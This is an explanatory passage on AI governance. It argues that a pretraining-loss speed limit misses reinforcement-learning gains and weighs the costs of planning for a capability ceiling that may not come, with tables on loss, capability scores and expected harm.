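Reinforcement learning follows pretraining and rewards a model for completing tasks such as writing code. It can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, from the Chinese-language column 极客慢生活 (2026), gives more of Kaplan's figures.

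| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, the index rose from 130 to 140 between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the loss hardly changed.

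A limit on loss would still slow progress, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates by how much. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The estimate may also overstate the slowdown, because developers who had reached the limit would put more money and people into other methods. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

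Comparing developers is difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If the first splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 180, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65, so the second would seem far closer to the limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that the companies also use different test data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

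Developers could fix the token problem by dividing the loss by the number of characters and using the same secret text for every model, but that wouldn't fix the omission of reinforcement learning. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These don't measure capability directly, but a sharp rise in the share of research that AI does would be an early warning that progress might speed up. The evidence favours a limit that combines loss with tests of the finished model, since either measure alone has an obvious loophole.

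### The costs of planning for the wrong future

Suppose the expected harm from advanced AI is 100 if no safe ceiling arrives and zero if one does. Preparing for continued progress costs 5 in either case and prevents 30% of the harm. The table shows the total cost of each choice under these invented numbers.

| | A safe ceiling arrives | No safe ceiling arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on a ceiling | 0 | 100 |
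| Prepare for continued progress | 5 | 75 |

If *q* is the chance of a safe ceiling, preparation pays when

5 < (1 − *q*) × 30,

that is, when *q* is below about 83%. Someone would have to be very confident in a safe ceiling to skip the preparation. At the 41% from the four claims, relying on a ceiling has an expected cost of 59, compared with about 46 for preparing.

The answer changes if preparation is expensive or dangerous. A measure that costs 40 and prevents 30% of the harm is never worthwhile, even if there is certain to be no ceiling. Sabotaging a rival's data centres could be such a measure, because it might start a war over a project that would have levelled off harmlessly. A long halt to AI development would delay useful products and medical research, so its supporters need to show that it prevents enough harm to justify the delay.

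Preparing for progress that then stops is also an easier mistake to correct than relying on a ceiling that doesn't come. If progress stops, governments can relax safety rules and companies can move staff to other work, although they won't recover all the money they spent. If the ceiling doesn't come, a government that relied on it may have to build its defences in a hurry, after the models that threaten it already exist. This difference favours reversible preparations, and it counts against a pre-emptive attack as much as against doing nothing.

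### Measures that help either way

Faster patching helps whether or not attackers' capabilities reach a ceiling. The average number of known but unpatched flaws equals the rate of discovery times the average repair time. If researchers find ten serious flaws a month in a company's software and repairs take 90 days, about 30 are open at any moment. Cutting the repair time to 30 days leaves about ten. That reduction helps even if attackers stop improving, and it helps more if they get better at turning known flaws into working attacks, because each open flaw is then more dangerous.

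Better tests would show whether a plateau is real. Most tests contain mistakes that keep the practical top score below 100%. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives the example of ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, in which about 6% of the validation set's labels are wrong or ambiguous. A classifier that got every clear picture right might score only about 94%, and small differences near that level could be noise.

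Epoch's research test has no maximum score, because it compares the model's gain with the gain from a human-designed method. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15%, but a model that invented a method better than the human one would score above 100%. Testers can also record the time and money a model needs, as AISI did on Zero Energy. In contests between models, they can reduce the stronger side's computing power until the results are even, and record how large a reduction that took.

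Such tests can have their own limits, since a research problem may leave little room for improvement and the time a model takes can't fall below zero. They also cost more to run than a list of questions with known answers. But if scores stopped rising on several of them while developers kept spending heavily, a government would have a much better reason to plan for a ceiling than it has now.
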